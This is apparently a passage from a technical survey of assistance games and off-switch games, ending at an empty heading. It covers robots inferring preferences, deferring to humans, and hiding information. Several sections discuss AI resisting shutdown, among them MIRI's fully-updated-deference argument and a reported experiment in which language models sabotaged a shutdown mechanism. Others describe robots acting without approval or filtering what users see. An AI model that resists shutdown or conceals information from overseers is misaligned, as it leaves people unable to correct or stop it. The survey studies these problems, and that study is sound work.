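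People have less reason to exaggerate their preferences when their signals are actions that also affect them directly. Suppose three colleagues each choose one song for the office, and the robot then plays one more from the genre they chose most often, picking at random if there is a tie. One of them values jazz at 0.5, rock at 0.4 and folk at 0.1, and she expects one colleague to choose rock and the other folk. If she chooses jazz, the three genres tie and the robot's song is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she chooses rock, the robot plays rock, which is worth 0.4, so in an ordinary vote she would vote for rock. But here she also has to listen to the song she chooses. Choosing rock would lose her 0.1 on that song and gain her only about 0.07 on the robot's, so she chooses jazz.

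More turns strengthen the effect. Suppose each person has T turns before the robot acts once. Let R be the value of her favourite and Δ the gap between it and her next choice. Someone who shows her favourite less than a share γ of the time gives up at least (1 − γ)TΔ, while the robot's single action can't gain her more than R. So if

T > R / ((1 − γ)Δ),

she would do better to be honest throughout. For the jazz lover, ten turns are the threshold at γ = 1/2. With more than that, she can't profit by making another genre look like her favourite.

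Unfortunately, robots are usually useful because they do far more than the people who instruct them. If the robot played ten songs after each person's single choice, the jazz lover would gain 0.67 by choosing rock and lose only 0.1. Two people sharing the office-supplies robot could also mislead it while losing little, because its 90 items would far outnumber their own few.

Honest demonstrations can also lead the robot to a poor choice when it serves several people. Suppose two of three colleagues value jazz at 0.5 and rock at 0.45, and the third values rock at 1 and everything else at 0. Jazz is worth 1 in total and rock 1.9, but a robot that sees only their favourites will play jazz. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several humans, a robot that learns this way can keep losing value in every round, even if everyone is honest and never makes mistakes. They propose that the robot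 refuse to carry out the same request twice for the same person, which leads each person to reveal their second and third choices. With M options, the best possible total is then at most on the order of √(M log M) times what the robot achieves. This guarantee is weak when there are many options, because a ranking doesn't show how strongly each person prefers one option to another.

### Information written for machines

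People the robot doesn't serve can also design information for it. If the robot shops for the human, for example, sellers have a reason to write descriptions that appeal to it.

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for signs of this on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They define a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that influences AI agents without making the choices noticeably worse for humans. A seller might create one unintentionally, for example by copying listings that sell well.

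They measured how much a listing's text helps to predict whether an AI agent will select it. First, they had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, select or pass over each listing. Then they trained copies of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, to predict these decisions with and without the text. They call the improvement in prediction, measured in bits, machine-usable information. They balanced the sample between selected and rejected listings, so a text could provide at most one bit on average.

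Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 provided 0.645 bits. Later ones provided 0.143 bits more, about 40% of the possible increase. Controlling for price, reviews and similar factors reduced the rise to 0.117 bits. AI-assisted rewriting doesn't seem to explain the rise, since having GPT-5-mini rephrase old listings added only 0.018 bits. Drug descriptions, which follow standard templates, showed no clear change over the same period. In a study with human readers, the information they could use changed by −0.015 bits (95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.014).

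The data are observational, and Frey and Ethayarajh don't claim that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers intended it. The decisions also came from a model they prompted themselves, not from agents spending real money.

More machine-usable information doesn't always mean more persuasion, either. A word like "junk" raises Frey and Ethayarajh's measure of this information because it makes rejection easier to predict. They connect the measure to Bayesian persuasion through a case in which the sender and the receiver are both rewarded for accurate predictions, so their interests are aligned, as they are when full disclosure is best. The measure could rise by the same amount whether a seller describes a product more clearly, which helps the person whose robot is shopping, or finds words that sway shopping agents in the seller's favor.

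## What changes when the human can also switch the robot off, or when the robot has private information?

In the games so far, the robot's reply was final. Once it had seen two paperclips and decided to make 90 more, the human could not stop it. An off switch gives her a second move, which is useful only if the robot does not disable it.

### The original off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, let the robot move first. It is considering an action that is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

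- It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which is worth U to both players.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her its plan and wait. She then lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A human who makes no mistakes lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is positive. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], and the better of the other two options is worth max(E[U], 0), where E is the average under the robot's beliefs. The first value is never smaller, and it is larger whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. So a robot that is unsure whether its plan is good for her does best to wait and let her decide.

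This works because her decision depends on U, so the robot can learn about U from it. If lightning sometimes hit the switch at random, waiting for it would be worth a weighted average of E[U] and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

The theorem also assumes that she decides well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler would use an off switch badly, so the car shouldn't offer one.

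### The human sends her preferences first

Benavoli and colleagues add a move by the human at the start, which turns this into a signalling game. In their example, she wants a good risotto:

1. Chance draws her utility function, which gives the value of each recipe to her, and the errors she will make when choosing.
2. She sends the robot a list of comparisons, for example that she prefers 6.5 units of butter to 3.5.
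3. The robot uses the list to update its beliefs about her utility function.
4. The robot compares a new recipe with the best one she already knows. It can make the new one, do nothing or defer to her.
5. If it defers, she approves the new recipe or switches the robot off and keeps the old one.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) had already put the game in standard game-theoretic form in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*. In their version, the human is rational with some probability and otherwise picks whatever is worst for her. Benavoli and colleagues object that this is an odd model of irrationality and that the robot never learns her preferences. In their model, she chooses correctly when one recipe is much better than the other, and almost at random when the two are nearly equally good.

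Their main results depend on whether she makes errors and whether the robot is uncertain about her utility function:

| | Robot is certain | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human makes no errors | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is best |
| Human makes errors | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the robot has enough to learn from her choice |

A robot that is certain what the human should choose gains nothing from letting her choose, and if she might make a mistake, it does better to decide for her. Benavoli and colleagues interpret a refusal to defer as disabling the off switch, so they conclude that when the human is error-prone, the robot must be uncertain for the switch to stay enabled. The table shows that uncertainty alone isn't sufficient.

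In these results, each type of human can send only one message, so she reports her comparisons without considering their effect on the robot. The game has the timing of a signalling game, but the human behaves much like the expert demonstrator of earlier sections.

### A worked case

Suppose that after reading her list, the robot believes the gain from the new recipe is normally distributed with mean μ = 0.5 and standard deviation s = 1. Making the new recipe at once is then worth 0.5 more in expectation than keeping the old one.

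If the robot defers, she judges each recipe with a random error of standard deviation σ. It follows from a formula in Benavoli and colleagues' paper that deferring is worth

μ Φ(μ/S) + (s²/S) φ(μ/S), with S = √(s² + 2σ²),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. With s = 1, this is 0.70 if she makes no errors, 0.53 if σ = 1 and 0.41 if σ = 2. The robot defers in the first two cases and acts in the third. It switches from one to the other when σ is about 1.17.

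The table shows how the value of deferring changes with the robot's uncertainty. Acting at once is worth 0.5 throughout.

| Robot's standard deviation | No errors | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

A theorem in the original paper separates the two forces at work. Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the robot go ahead, and let C be the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. If the robot's belief is normal, waiting gains

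s² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

over its next best option. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random, like lightning. The first term measures how strongly her decision responds to the true value, multiplied by how much the robot has to learn. At σ = 1 and s = 1, the gain is 0.221 − 0.193 = 0.028. At σ = 2, it is 0.131 − 0.217 = −0.086.

An engineer can make the robot defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but it may then defer when acting would be better. Suppose the right standard deviation, σ, is 1, but she sets it to 2. The robot then estimates that deferring is worth 0.73, compared with 0.5 for acting, so it defers, even though deferring is really worth only 0.41. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that such a robot produces less value, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

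### What it costs to ask

Benavoli and colleagues then penalise each message in proportion to its length, and add a small extra penalty for deferring because it requires another exchange.

A robot that is certain now never defers, even to a human who makes no errors, because the cost breaks the tie in the first table. An uncertain robot defers only if the benefit exceeds the cost. In the worked case with s = 1, it would accept a cost of up to 0.20 to consult a human who makes no errors, but only 0.028 to consult one with σ = 1.

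Benavoli and colleagues advise a human who values her off switch not to penalise the robot for sending messages. This helps when she has chosen the penalty herself, such as a deduction from the robot's reward for each interruption. But if a question takes a minute of her time, a robot that ignored the lost time would serve her less well.

They also ran 1,000 simulations to see what happens when the robot can only approximate its beliefs. In each run they drew a utility function at random, produced 30 comparisons with σ = 1, and calculated what the robot would do under four methods of learning from them. One method kept only the most probable utility function, while the other three kept a probability distribution, with different degrees of accuracy.

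The robot that kept a single estimate never deferred. This follows from the theorem, so the simulation doesn't add independent evidence for it. The other three robots made similar decisions to one another, which is more useful to an engineer because it suggests that a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none.

Forced choices can also make people look more error-prone than they are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone who must choose between two options she can't compare. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she always has a preference will attribute the reversal to error, and so will have less reason to defer to her. Developers of language models commonly collect preferences this way. The paper proposes letting people say that they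 can't choose.

### Does it ever pay to mislead the robot?

In one part of their analysis, Benavoli and colleagues let the human choose what to report. For each pair of options, she can say that she prefers one, prefers the other, or can't tell them apart. They state that the honest report is always her best action, because the robot tries to maximise her payoff.

This is consistent with the office-supplies game, where a human who slightly prefers paperclips gains by departing from expert behaviour. She makes one of each to get the reply that is best for her, and a robot that understands her strategy ends up with a correct belief. If the robot instead takes her answers literally, a true answer may not produce the best reply.

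Suppose the office-supplies robot asks the human which item she prefers, takes her answer literally, and cannot check with her again. If θ = 0.52, the true answer is paperclips, and the robot makes 90 of them. If she claims to have no preference, it makes 50 of each, which is worth 3.2 more to her. Her answer affects her payoff only through what the robot makes, so she does better by giving the false one.

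Honesty is therefore safe only under some further condition. It is safe if the human can describe her preferences precisely enough, for example by stating θ. It is also safe if both players understand "no preference" to mean "some of each, please", since the answer is then no longer misleading. In the off-switch game, it is also safe if the robot defers to a human who makes no errors, because she then gets the better option whatever she reported earlier.

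Benavoli and colleagues concede that honesty may not be the human's best strategy when her choices contain random errors. Suppose she would enjoy the new recipe more, but a passing error makes the old one look better. At that moment, she thinks her best message is one that convinces the robot that the old recipe is better, which is a mistake given her underlying tastes. They expect honesty to be best over many rounds, where her long-run payoff matters more than a momentary error, but they leave the proof to later work.

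Because she makes errors, exaggerating can also serve her underlying tastes. In the worked case with s = 1 and σ = 1, suppose the new recipe is worth 0.2 more to her than the old one. The robot defers, she approves the recipe only 56% of the time, and her average gain is 0.11. If she had exaggerated her preference enough to raise the robot's mean from 0.5 to 0.6, the robot would have made the new recipe without asking, and she would have gained the full 0.2. This requires her to be more careful when she writes the message than when she faces the switch, which is plausible if she writes at leisure and the robot interrupts her later.

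### The robot that has learned enough

The robot has less reason to defer to the human as it learns. In the worked case, the advantage of deferring to a human who makes no errors is 0.20 when the standard deviation of the robot's belief is 1, 0.04 when it is 0.5 and 0.002 when it is 0.25. At a standard deviation of 0.25, a small error by the human (σ = 0.2) is enough to make the robot act without her.

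Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky, call this the problem of fully updated deference. Their objection goes beyond deference fading. A robot that expects to learn more about the human can refuse to shut down now, keep gathering evidence, and then act on its final beliefs.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a machine with three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When its programmers try to switch it off, it could let them, reasoning that whatever they do next will probably suit human preferences better than its own guess. But its own theories imply that it would do even better by resisting, finding out which theory is right and then filling the universe with that item.

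Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this gap. Their theorem assumes that the human's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. In the worked case with s = 1, disabling the switch and then learning U exactly from another source would be worth 0.70. This is the same as deferring to a human who makes no errors, and more than the 0.53 from deferring to one with σ = 1.

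The essay prints an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. Russell makes several replies:

- A robot could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every better goal a probability of zero.
- "Do nothing and keep observing" is itself an action that the robot can propose to her. Unless it is certain of her answer, it has a reason to let her veto that too, and if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, there is no problem.
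- If the prior leaves out her exact utility function but includes one that is only 0.1% different, she still gets at least 99.9% of what she could have had.

Yudkowsky answers that the robot can stop learning before it is certain. It stops when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, and it can predict that point and protect itself in advance. He also expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write would leave the robot's average estimate far from what people value.

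Russell's second reply is right about a robot whose prior includes the truth, as long as the human judges well. It doesn't answer the paperclip example, where every theory the machine considers implies that shutting it down is a mistake. That machine would treat the programmers' order as an error, so the theorem no longer applies, because it covers only a human who makes no errors by the robot's standards. Much therefore depends on whether the prior is misspecified, and Carey's faulty robots show how an error in the model can lead a robot to disobey an order to stop.

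The human benefits when the robot refuses to obey a mistaken order, provided the robot's final beliefs are correct. If those beliefs are wrong, the robot sees the least reason to let her switch it off when she most needs to.

In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues propose a safeguard that doesn't rely on the robot's uncertainty. The robot ranks its actions first by whether they comply with a shutdown order and uses their value for the task only to break ties. No amount of useful work can then outweigh the order, however much the robot has learned. But if the robot is never quite sure that it will comply perfectly, a strict ranking would make it give up any amount of useful work for a tiny increase in the probability of compliance.

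The paper motivates this proposal with an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down partway through. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. The models weren't playing an assistance game, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem or the objection to it, but it shows that systems may resist shutdown without being told to.

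### When the robot knows something she doesn't

The original theorem also assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the robot still share a payoff, and the human still makes the best use of what she knows, but each may see something the other doesn't.

In their main example, she wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has code that works on only one of them, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

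| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the robot always defers, the human can't tell which code it has. She stops the robot on version 1.0, where running the code loses 1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where running the code gains 2 on average. The pair's average payoff is 1.

The human and the robot do better if the robot runs the older code immediately, where the worst outcome is −1, and defers to her only when it has the newer code, which could crash her computer. When it defers, she again allows the code only on version 2.0. Their average payoff is now (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and every other pair of strategies does worse. A robot that shares her interests exactly therefore acts without her approval half the time.

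In the best pair, the robot's request for permission is a signal, because it asks only when it has the newer code. In this example, the human would make the same decisions if she ignored the signal and relied on the average for her own version, so the robot would still have the same reason to bypass her.

Garber and colleagues show that if the robot knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, some best pair of strategies has the robot always defer. If instead the human knows nothing relevant that the robot doesn't, some best pair has the robot never defer. Between these extremes, the robot does not necessarily defer more as the human learns more.

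To show this, they split the older system into versions 1.0 and 1.1 and consider two other types of code:

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the robot should always defer, and the average is 1. If she can see the full number, the average from always deferring rises to 7/6. But she can now stop code B on version 1.0 and allow it on 1.1, so the average rises further, to 4/3, if the robot runs code A at once and asks her only about code B. Better information has made her decisions more valuable, but the robot should now consult her less often.

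Communication can have a similar effect. If the robot can send enough messages to tell the human everything it has seen, at least one optimal pair of policies has it always defer. In the file-deletion game, it could tell her which code it has, and she would get the oracle value of 2. But when the set of messages is limited, adding one more can move the robot from always deferring to almost never deferring.

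More information or more messages never lower the payoff of the best pair, but they may lower the actual payoff if the human doesn't consider what she can infer from the robot's decision to defer. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs in such a model may leave out things she cares about. For instance, if she values being asked, the payoff of 1.75 in the file-deletion game overstates how well the robot has served her.

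### Hiding information to help her

A robot can also influence the human's decision by changing what she sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether a robot that shares her goals would ever hide information from her. They call an action interfering if it gives her strictly less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

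If the robot has no private information, it never needs to interfere with what the human observes. Suppose the robot tries to install software on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the robot turns logging on, she runs it only when the installation succeeded, and gains 0.5 on average. The robot therefore does best to turn logging on, even though the log reveals its failures.

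Private information changes this. In another example, the human asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics processors. The robot knows which versions are compatible with the rest of her system, but it can influence her only by removing versions from the list. If one of three available versions is compatible, she has a one in three chance of picking it from the full list, but is certain to pick it if the robot hides the other two. Every optimal pair of strategies in this game involves hiding something, and she doesn't have to know that the robot is doing so.

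Whether this counts as hiding information depends on what she knows about the robot's strategy. If the robot removed versions at random, she would learn less from a shorter list. But if she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible ones, she can learn from the shorter list which versions will work, which she couldn't learn from the full list.

Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which compares whole strategies instead of single actions. Their main result is that every such game has an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot's strategy doesn't interfere in this sense. To prove it, they start from any optimal pair and replace the robot's strategy with a more informative one. The human can always ignore the extra information and act as before, so the payoff doesn't fall.

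This theorem describes the best pair of strategies, but a real human may not follow hers. Suppose she has to choose between two ordinary computers with chips from different makers. She cares a little about the maker and a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics. The robot will later have to choose for her between a graphics computer and an ordinary one. If she picks her favourite now, the robot learns only which maker she prefers. It can find out whether she prefers graphics computers by making one of the two look like one.

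In principle, the robot doesn't have to deceive her like this. She could pick the first computer to mean "graphics" and the second to mean "ordinary", but she and the robot would have to agree on that code, and she would sometimes have to give up the computer she prefers. Emmons and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if both players can send each other free messages.

Human error can give the robot another reason to hide information. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual shows the human which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. She makes mistakes according to the usual model, with β = 1. With the summary, she chooses between expected values of 4 and 0 and averages 3.93. With the manual, she averages only 3.86, because she makes more mistakes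 when the difference is 1. This result depends on the assumption that people choose less carefully when they know that less is at stake.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and the robot sees the second for some of them. The robot can hide products from the human before she chooses. When the robot had no private information, hiding products only made the outcome worse. When it knew more, hiding more products improved the outcome, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also wastes what the human knows about it.

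The best amount to hide also depended on how reliably she chose. If she chooses at random, she averages 1.00 without help. A robot that knows the second number for two products can raise this to about 1.21 by hiding all but the one it thinks best, which amounts to choosing for her. If she makes no mistakes, she averages about 1.33 without help, and hiding four products would waste most of what she knows.

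Emmons and colleagues point out that assistants that search the web and return a summary already filter what their users see. Users who know how the assistant selects its material can allow for what it leaves out, but otherwise they can't tell from a short list whether it removed bad options or good ones. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems disclose when they have withheld something and let the user see it anyway.

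## Can the two players compute or learn a good equilibrium?

The office-supplies game is small enough to solve by hand, but the number of possible plans grows quickly. If θ can take 10 values and each player still has three actions, the human has 3^10 = 59,049 plans and the robot has 3^3 = 27. That makes about 1.6 million pairs of plans, and each additional value of θ triples the number.

A computer doesn't have to check every combination of plans. Given a plan for the robot, the human's best action for each θ is easy to find, because she knows θ and can look up the robot's reply to each action. Checking 27 robot plans against 10 values of θ and three actions takes only 810 payoff calculations. But this shortcut doesn't reduce the number of robot plans. If each player had 20 actions, the robot would have 20^20 plans, or about 10^26.

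### A coordinator who doesn't know θ

In games with many steps, each player's plan can depend on everything that has happened so far. When teammates have different private information, finding their best joint plan is very hard in general, and known methods take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are easier because the only private information is θ.

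The argument uses an imaginary coordinator that sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the human a rule, such as "make staples if θ is below 0.45 and paperclips otherwise", and gives the robot an action. The human applies the rule to her own θ. The coordinator sees what she does and updates its beliefs about θ, just as the robot would.

This turns the two-player game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which a single decision-maker acts without seeing the whole situation. The number of possible situations is only the number of visible states times the number of values of θ. The coordinator knows exactly what the robot knows, so there is an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current visible state and the robot's current belief about θ.

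The problem can still be very hard because the coordinator has so many rules to choose from. With 10 values of θ and three actions for each player, it has 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147 options at every step.

### Leaving her rules out of the search

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, applies the shortcut from the one-round game to every step of a longer game. The algorithm works backwards from the end. Each plan σ that the robot might follow specifies its response to every human action, so the algorithm can calculate what each action is worth to a human with a given θ and keep only the best one.

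Let s be the state of the task together with θ. If the robot's plan σ starts with action r, its value is

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max over h of Σ T(s, h, r, s′) α_σ(h)(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of reaching s′, γ is a discount on later rewards, and σ(h) is what remains of the robot's plan after the human does h. Because the formula finds her best action directly, the algorithm has to search only over the robot's actions. In the example above, it has three options at each step instead of 177,147. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still the best joint plan.

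They tested the method on a cooking task where only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients, the times to find the robot's best plan were:

| Possible recipes | Standard method | Faster method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the faster one took five seconds. For bigger kitchens, the same idea was applied to a method that samples possible futures instead of examining them all. With four recipes and four ingredients, the pair scored an average of 0.63 after 30,000 samples, compared with 0.43 without the shortcut. A score of 1 would mean they always made the right dish. Both averages had wide margins of error.

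The human doesn't have to be perfectly rational. The algorithm can replace her best action with a probability for each action, as long as these probabilities depend on what the actions are worth to her.

The solutions include signals that nobody programmed. In one kitchen, a sandwich needs meat and two pieces of bread, while soup needs meat, bread and two portions of tomato. The robot starts with the meat. A human who wants soup then adds tomato, and one who wants a sandwich waits a turn, because bread goes in both dishes. When the human instead cooked as if she were alone and the robot interpreted her actions that way, the pair made the wrong dish up to half the time.

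This method is for planning rather than learning. Somebody has to list the possible values of θ and assign them probabilities, and the human has to play her half of the solution, or at least choose according to the model of human choice used in the algorithm.

### Learning over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask whether the two players can find a good joint plan while they play. In their repeated game, θ has no prior and can change between rounds, following any sequence θ₁, …, θ_T that doesn't depend on how the two have played. After each round, the robot sees the payoff they both received, but not what another reply would have earned.

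Their measure of success is *assistance regret*. It compares what the pair earned with a share α of what the best fixed pair of plans would have earned over the same rounds:

α × max over (π_H, π_R) of Σ u(π_H, π_R; θ_t) − Σ u(h_t, r_t; θ_t).

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the pair earns at least the share α of the best joint payoff.

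The main theorem gives efficient algorithms for both players that achieve this with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. This value comes from the maximum coverage problem, where the goal is to cover as much as possible with a limited number of sets.

### Choosing replies is a covering problem

The robot's plan works like a menu. It offers the human one reply for each action she could take, and she picks the combination of action and reply that she likes best. If S is the set of combinations on offer, the menu is worth

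V_θ(S) = max over (h, r) in S of u(h, r; θ)

to a human with hidden value θ. The problem is to choose a menu that does well across all the values of θ that come up.

Suppose a human wants one of six drinks, each equally likely, and can ring either of two bells. The robot responds to each bell by bringing one of three trays. The human gets 1 if her drink is on the tray and 0 otherwise.

| Tray | Drinks |
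|---|---|
| A | Coffee, tea, juice, milk |
| B | Coffee, tea, cocoa |
| C | Juice, milk, water |

The best plan is to assign B to one bell and C to the other, which covers all six drinks. A robot that chose the most useful tray first would take A, which covers four. Adding B or C would then cover only one more, so the pair would succeed five times out of six.

Tray B adds three drinks to an empty menu but only one to a menu that already has A. Adding an item to a menu never helps more after other items have been added. Mathematicians call this property *submodularity*, and it holds in every assistance game of this kind because the human takes only the best option on offer. It allows an algorithm to find a reasonably good menu without trying every possible one.

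The algorithm first allows fractional menus, such as one where each bell brings half of tray B and half of tray C. A simplified formula adds up the fractions, so it counts every drink as fully covered. Finding the best fractional menu is easy because the formula is concave, so small improvements can't get stuck at a menu that is worse than the best one.

A real robot has to bring a whole tray, so the algorithm draws one at random for each bell. In this example, a human who wants coffee can't get it if both bells get tray C, which happens a quarter of the time. The fractional menu seemed to be worth 1, but the menu drawn from it is worth 3/4 on average. With k bells and k trays that have no drinks in common, the average would be 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, which falls towards 1 − 1/e as k grows. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues draw menus in a way that never does worse than this limit.

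No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard (formally, RP = NP). The proof turns any covering problem into an assistance game like the one with the trays. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that beating 1 − 1/e is hard for covering problems, so it is hard for assistance games too.

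The result applies even when signals are free, but the difficulty comes from having too few of them. With a third bell, the human could ask for the tray she wants. With very few bells, a computer can try every menu, and this example has only nine. The problem is hard when the human has many signals but the robot has many more replies.

### Keeping the two players together

A good menu is useful only if both players follow it. In the theorem, the human runs the joint planner alone. Each round, she uses the past values of θ to calculate a plan for both players, then plays her half. The robot doesn't know the plan. For each of her actions, it keeps a separate record of the payoffs from different replies, and it favours replies that have done well recently.

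The robot has to learn again whenever the human's plan changes, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed a planner that changes the plan only about √T times. A robot following a target that changes p times loses about √(Tp) in total. With p = √T, this is √(T × √T) = T^(3/4), which is the rate at which regret grows, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the number of actions. The robot can use any learning algorithm that tracks a changing target as well as possible.

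The players can do better if they agree on a code before the first round. Whenever the human's plan changes, she plays a secret sequence of actions as an alarm, then uses further actions to tell the robot its new plan. In an office-supplies game that lasts a million rounds, the alarm would be 26 actions long, so she would be very unlikely to produce it by accident. Three more actions would identify one of the robot's 27 plans. The robot then doesn't have to relearn anything, and regret over T rounds grows only as T^(1/2), which is the best possible rate.

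To cut the average shortfall per round tenfold, the players would need about 10,000 times as many rounds at the first rate, but about 100 times as many at the second. Whether they can reach the faster rate without a shared code is an open question.

### How much does the guarantee promise?

A 63% share can be less than the players would get without communicating. Suppose that in ten mornings of the breakfast game, the human wants coffee seven times and tea three times. The best fixed pair of plans earns 117, and 63% of that is about 74. If she fills the kettle every morning and the robot always makes coffee, they earn 90, even though the robot has learned nothing about what she wants. In the original office-supplies game, a robot that always makes 50 of each also beats its 63% benchmark without learning what the human wants.

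The guarantee is a minimum, and the algorithms may do much better in ordinary games. The guarantee may also be uninformative for many rounds. If each player has three actions and the constants that the theorem leaves out are set to 1, the first bound on regret exceeds the total number of rounds until well after the billionth round. With a shared code, the bound exceeds the total until about the five millionth round. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that theirs may depend too strongly on the number of actions.

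The assumption that the robot sees the payoff is strong. In the one-round game, a robot that made 90 paperclips after the human made two would see a payoff of 92θ and could calculate θ exactly. Seeing the payoff is very useful when the players share no code or prior, because it lets the robot find out which replies work. But a real robot can't observe how satisfied its owner is. It could ask her for a rating, but people make mistakes in ratings, and many won't bother to give them. In the bandit game of Chan and colleagues, the robot never saw how much the human enjoyed her coffee and had to infer it from her next request.

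It is even harder to imagine a person running the human's algorithm. She would have to remember every past θ, solve an optimisation problem each round and stick to her plan while the robot adapts to it. Most people would probably adapt to the robot instead, and the theorem doesn't cover that. A program could do the calculations for her, but if it knew θ and could talk to the robot, it could send θ directly.

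The human's preferences also can't depend on how the two have played. If an opponent could choose each θ after seeing their past play, no learning algorithm would work well. With three possible wishes and two signals, such an opponent can make the pair fall short of the best fixed plan by at least T/6 over T rounds. Real preferences aren't chosen to make the pair do badly, but they can change in response to what the robot does, as when someone grows tired of a drink because she gets it every day.

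### Learning from success alone

Much simpler players can sometimes learn a code too. Suppose both players in Lewis's signalling game get 1 if the receiver's action matches the state and 0 otherwise. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a common model of learning in such games, in which each player draws coloured balls from urns.

Suppose a human wants coffee half the time and tea the other half, and shows the robot a red or a blue card. She has an urn for each drink, containing one red and one blue ball. The robot has an urn for each card, containing one coffee ball and one tea ball. She draws a ball from the urn for the drink she wants and shows the card of that colour. The robot draws a ball from the urn for that card and makes the drink it drew. They put the balls back, and if the drink was right, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew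 from.

At first, they succeed half the time. Suppose that in the first round she wants coffee, shows red and gets coffee. Her coffee urn now has two red balls and one blue, and the robot's red urn has two coffee balls and one tea. If she wants coffee again, their chance of success is

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.61.

If she wants tea, it falls to 0.42, because the robot now tends to answer red with coffee. The average is 0.514, slightly better than before.

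Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that with two states, two signals and two actions, this process always converges to a perfect code. Either of the two perfect codes may emerge. Neither player needs to know the other's payoffs, or even that there is another player.

With more states, the players can get stuck. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) analysed the same process with any number of states and signals. The chance of success rises on average and eventually settles, but not necessarily at its maximum. For example, with three drinks and three cards, the human may end up using both red and blue for coffee, and green for both tea and juice. If she tries blue for tea, the robot makes coffee and neither adds a ball. They succeed every time she wants coffee and half the time otherwise, so two-thirds of the time overall.

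Hu and colleagues prove that any code has a positive probability of becoming permanent if it divides the states and signals into separate groups, each with either one state and its signals or one signal and its states. The success rate of such a code is the number of groups divided by the number of states. With ten states and ten signals, one state could have nine signals while the other nine states share the tenth. The pair would then succeed only 20% of the time, far below the 63% that the algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues guarantee. The theorem doesn't give the probability of such a bad result.

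In this model, unlike the breakfast and office-supplies games, a failed round earns nothing. If the human's own work were worth something even when the robot replied badly, both players would also add balls after failures, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

### Building houses in Minecraft

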